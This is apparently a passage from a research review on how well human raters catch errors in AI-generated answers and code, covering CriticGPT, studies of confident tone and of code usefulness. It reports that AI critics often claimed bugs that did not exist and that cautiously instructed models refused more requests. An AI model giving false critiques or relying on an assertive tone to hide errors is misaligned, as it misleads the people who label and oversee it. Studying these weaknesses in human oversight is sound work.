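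OpenAI also looked for errors in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. CriticGPT reviewed many of these answers, and whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

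The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of all flawless ratings were mistaken. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 6% comes from the same flagged answers or from all answers rated flawless. If it comes from all of them, part of the gap reflects CriticGPT's selection of suspicious answers. Contractors may also have accepted some false criticisms, since the models often reported bugs that didn't exist. Still, the review found hundreds of errors that the first rater had missed. Most of these answers contained no code, so the result is better evidence about ChatGPT's training data as a whole than about its code.

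### The effect of a confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined whether style affects how many factual errors people notice. The researchers gave several language models the same requests with different hidden instructions. One called for an authoritative and persuasive answer, another for a cautious and uncertain one, and two more varied the complexity of the language. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with no code or mathematics.

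Crowdworkers from the site Prolific then marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. Crowdworkers underreported factual errors overall, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without any special instruction, although the researchers found fewer.

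Besides tone, the hidden instructions affected answer length and refusals. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Models refused 24% of requests when instructed to be cautious, compared with 3.5% normally, and the researchers excluded refusals from the main comparison. The researchers' own annotations aren't a fully independent standard, since they knew what they were testing.

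An earlier part of the study suggests why tone has this effect. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly rated such answers as worse overall, but they also marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form a general impression, which then affects how they judge specific faults. In a program, a clear description or tidy layout could create a similar impression, but this experiment didn't test that.

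### Correct, useful and well-written code

A rater may notice a bug in a program and still prefer that program. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) showed 49 professional programmers code from five models, alongside the reference solution and the unit tests. For each problem, the programmers first judged whether the two pieces of code did the same thing, without knowing which one a model had written. They then rated how useful the model's code would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to fix. In pilot sessions, people finished 12 problems within an hour, an average of at most five minutes each.

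The researchers excluded three participants who worked unusually fast and performed worse than chance. In the remaining results, programmers rated 90 (42%) of the 213 pieces of code that failed their tests as at least somewhat useful. In one example, the code miscounted even and odd digits until someone added a call to Python's absolute-value function. The broken function for finding the largest number is just as easy to repair, by changing its starting value from zero to the first element. A rater who sees this could reasonably call the function the more helpful answer, especially if the guidelines define helpfulness by how much work an answer saves.

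Usefulness tracked the effort of fixing the code more closely (a correlation of 0.94) than it tracked perceived accuracy (0.87). The 42% isn't a typical rate, because the researchers deliberately included many problems where the code failed its tests but resembled the reference, or passed but looked different. Participants also imagined themselves as programmers who would go on editing the code. A nearly correct answer is of little use to someone who can't program and wants to run it as it stands.

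The programmers could see the reference solution and tests, but their judgments of accuracy still had a correlation of only 0.66 with the test results. HumanEval's original tests let some faulty programs pass, so the programmers may occasionally have been right when the tests were wrong. Dibia and colleagues don't report that the programmers could run the code in the survey.

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* covers the opposite case, where both programs are supposed to work and only style differs. Three experts rated each of 2,944 pairs on a six-point scale without a neutral option. For one pair of short Fibonacci functions, one expert strongly preferred the version with many comments, while the other two preferred the version with few. This kind of disagreement isn't evidence of poor checking, because neither preference is wrong.

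The same example also shows how easily a bug can go unmentioned when raters are asked about something else. The function is supposed to report incorrect input, but for Fibonacci number 0 it calls itself with negative numbers and then crashes. Adding comments doesn't change this. The experts had no reason to look for the bug, since they were asked which style they liked.

### Errors that qualified raters catch

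The same experiments also give good evidence that competent people find many errors. In 2024, the programmers who judged correctness for Liu and colleagues scored 16 points higher than Llama-3.1-405B, the best language model in the comparison, which scored 68.9%. On a task about extending a string into a palindrome, all three programmers who judged it chose correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 reported faults that the working program did not have. Those models are now old, so the gap does not show how people compare with current ones.

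The students in Wen's study rejected about 70% of the wrong programs that the model wrote before its extra training. They often went straight to lines that were likely to fail on unusual input, such as one that referred to an element that might not exist.

OpenAI's set of naturally occurring code errors consists entirely of ones that raters had caught during ordinary labelling for ChatGPT. The contractors' critiques contained far fewer false or trivial complaints than those written by AI models. Like missed bugs, false complaints can distort preference labels, because a rater who sees a bug that isn't there may mark down a working program.

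### What the experiments varied

The programmers in the code preference study scored 85%, while Wen's students were right only 54–69% of the time. The programmers chose between two short functions, and their score combined three votes, whereas the students gave single verdicts on much harder problems. The gap therefore should not be attributed to the raters' qualifications or the time they had.

Of the four conditions, OpenAI's study comes closest to isolating the means of checking. Contractors from the same pool wrote critiques with and without suggestions from CriticGPT, and those with suggestions covered serious problems more thoroughly. They also reported more false or trivial problems than contractors working alone, though fewer than the models did. Contractors could run code with or without CriticGPT, so the comparison measures the value of an AI critic, not of an execution environment.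 OpenAI also found that contractors who compared critiques agreed more often when they could see a description of the known bug. That supports giving raters a reference, although higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

None of these experiments gave comparable raters different amounts of time for the same task. The times they recorded can even make extra time look harmful to accuracy, since the programmers spent longer on efficiency and security than on correctness but scored lower on both. People take longer on hard questions and also get more of them wrong.

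The evidence on qualifications is just as indirect. Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that their study lacked raters with different levels of ability. OpenAI's researchers inferred from reading the critiques that missing knowledge had caused some failures, but they didn't compare contractors who had the knowledge with those who didn't. Hosking's crowdworkers missed errors that the researchers found, but the researchers also knew the purpose of the study and checked especially carefully.

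The programmers in the 2022 study gave different answers about the same code when asked whether it was equivalent to the reference and whether it was useful, so the question raters are asked affects the label. These experiments did not test whether guidelines that put correctness first would lead raters to find more bugs, or only to give more weight to those they already notice.

A direct test of whether an execution environment helps raters judge correctness could be small. Suppose programmers who could only read the code were right 75% of the time, and those who could run it were right 85% of the time. About 250 independent judgments from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. At 6.8 minutes per pair, this would take about 57 hours of programmers' time, compared with the 150 hours of human work that Wen and colleagues used.
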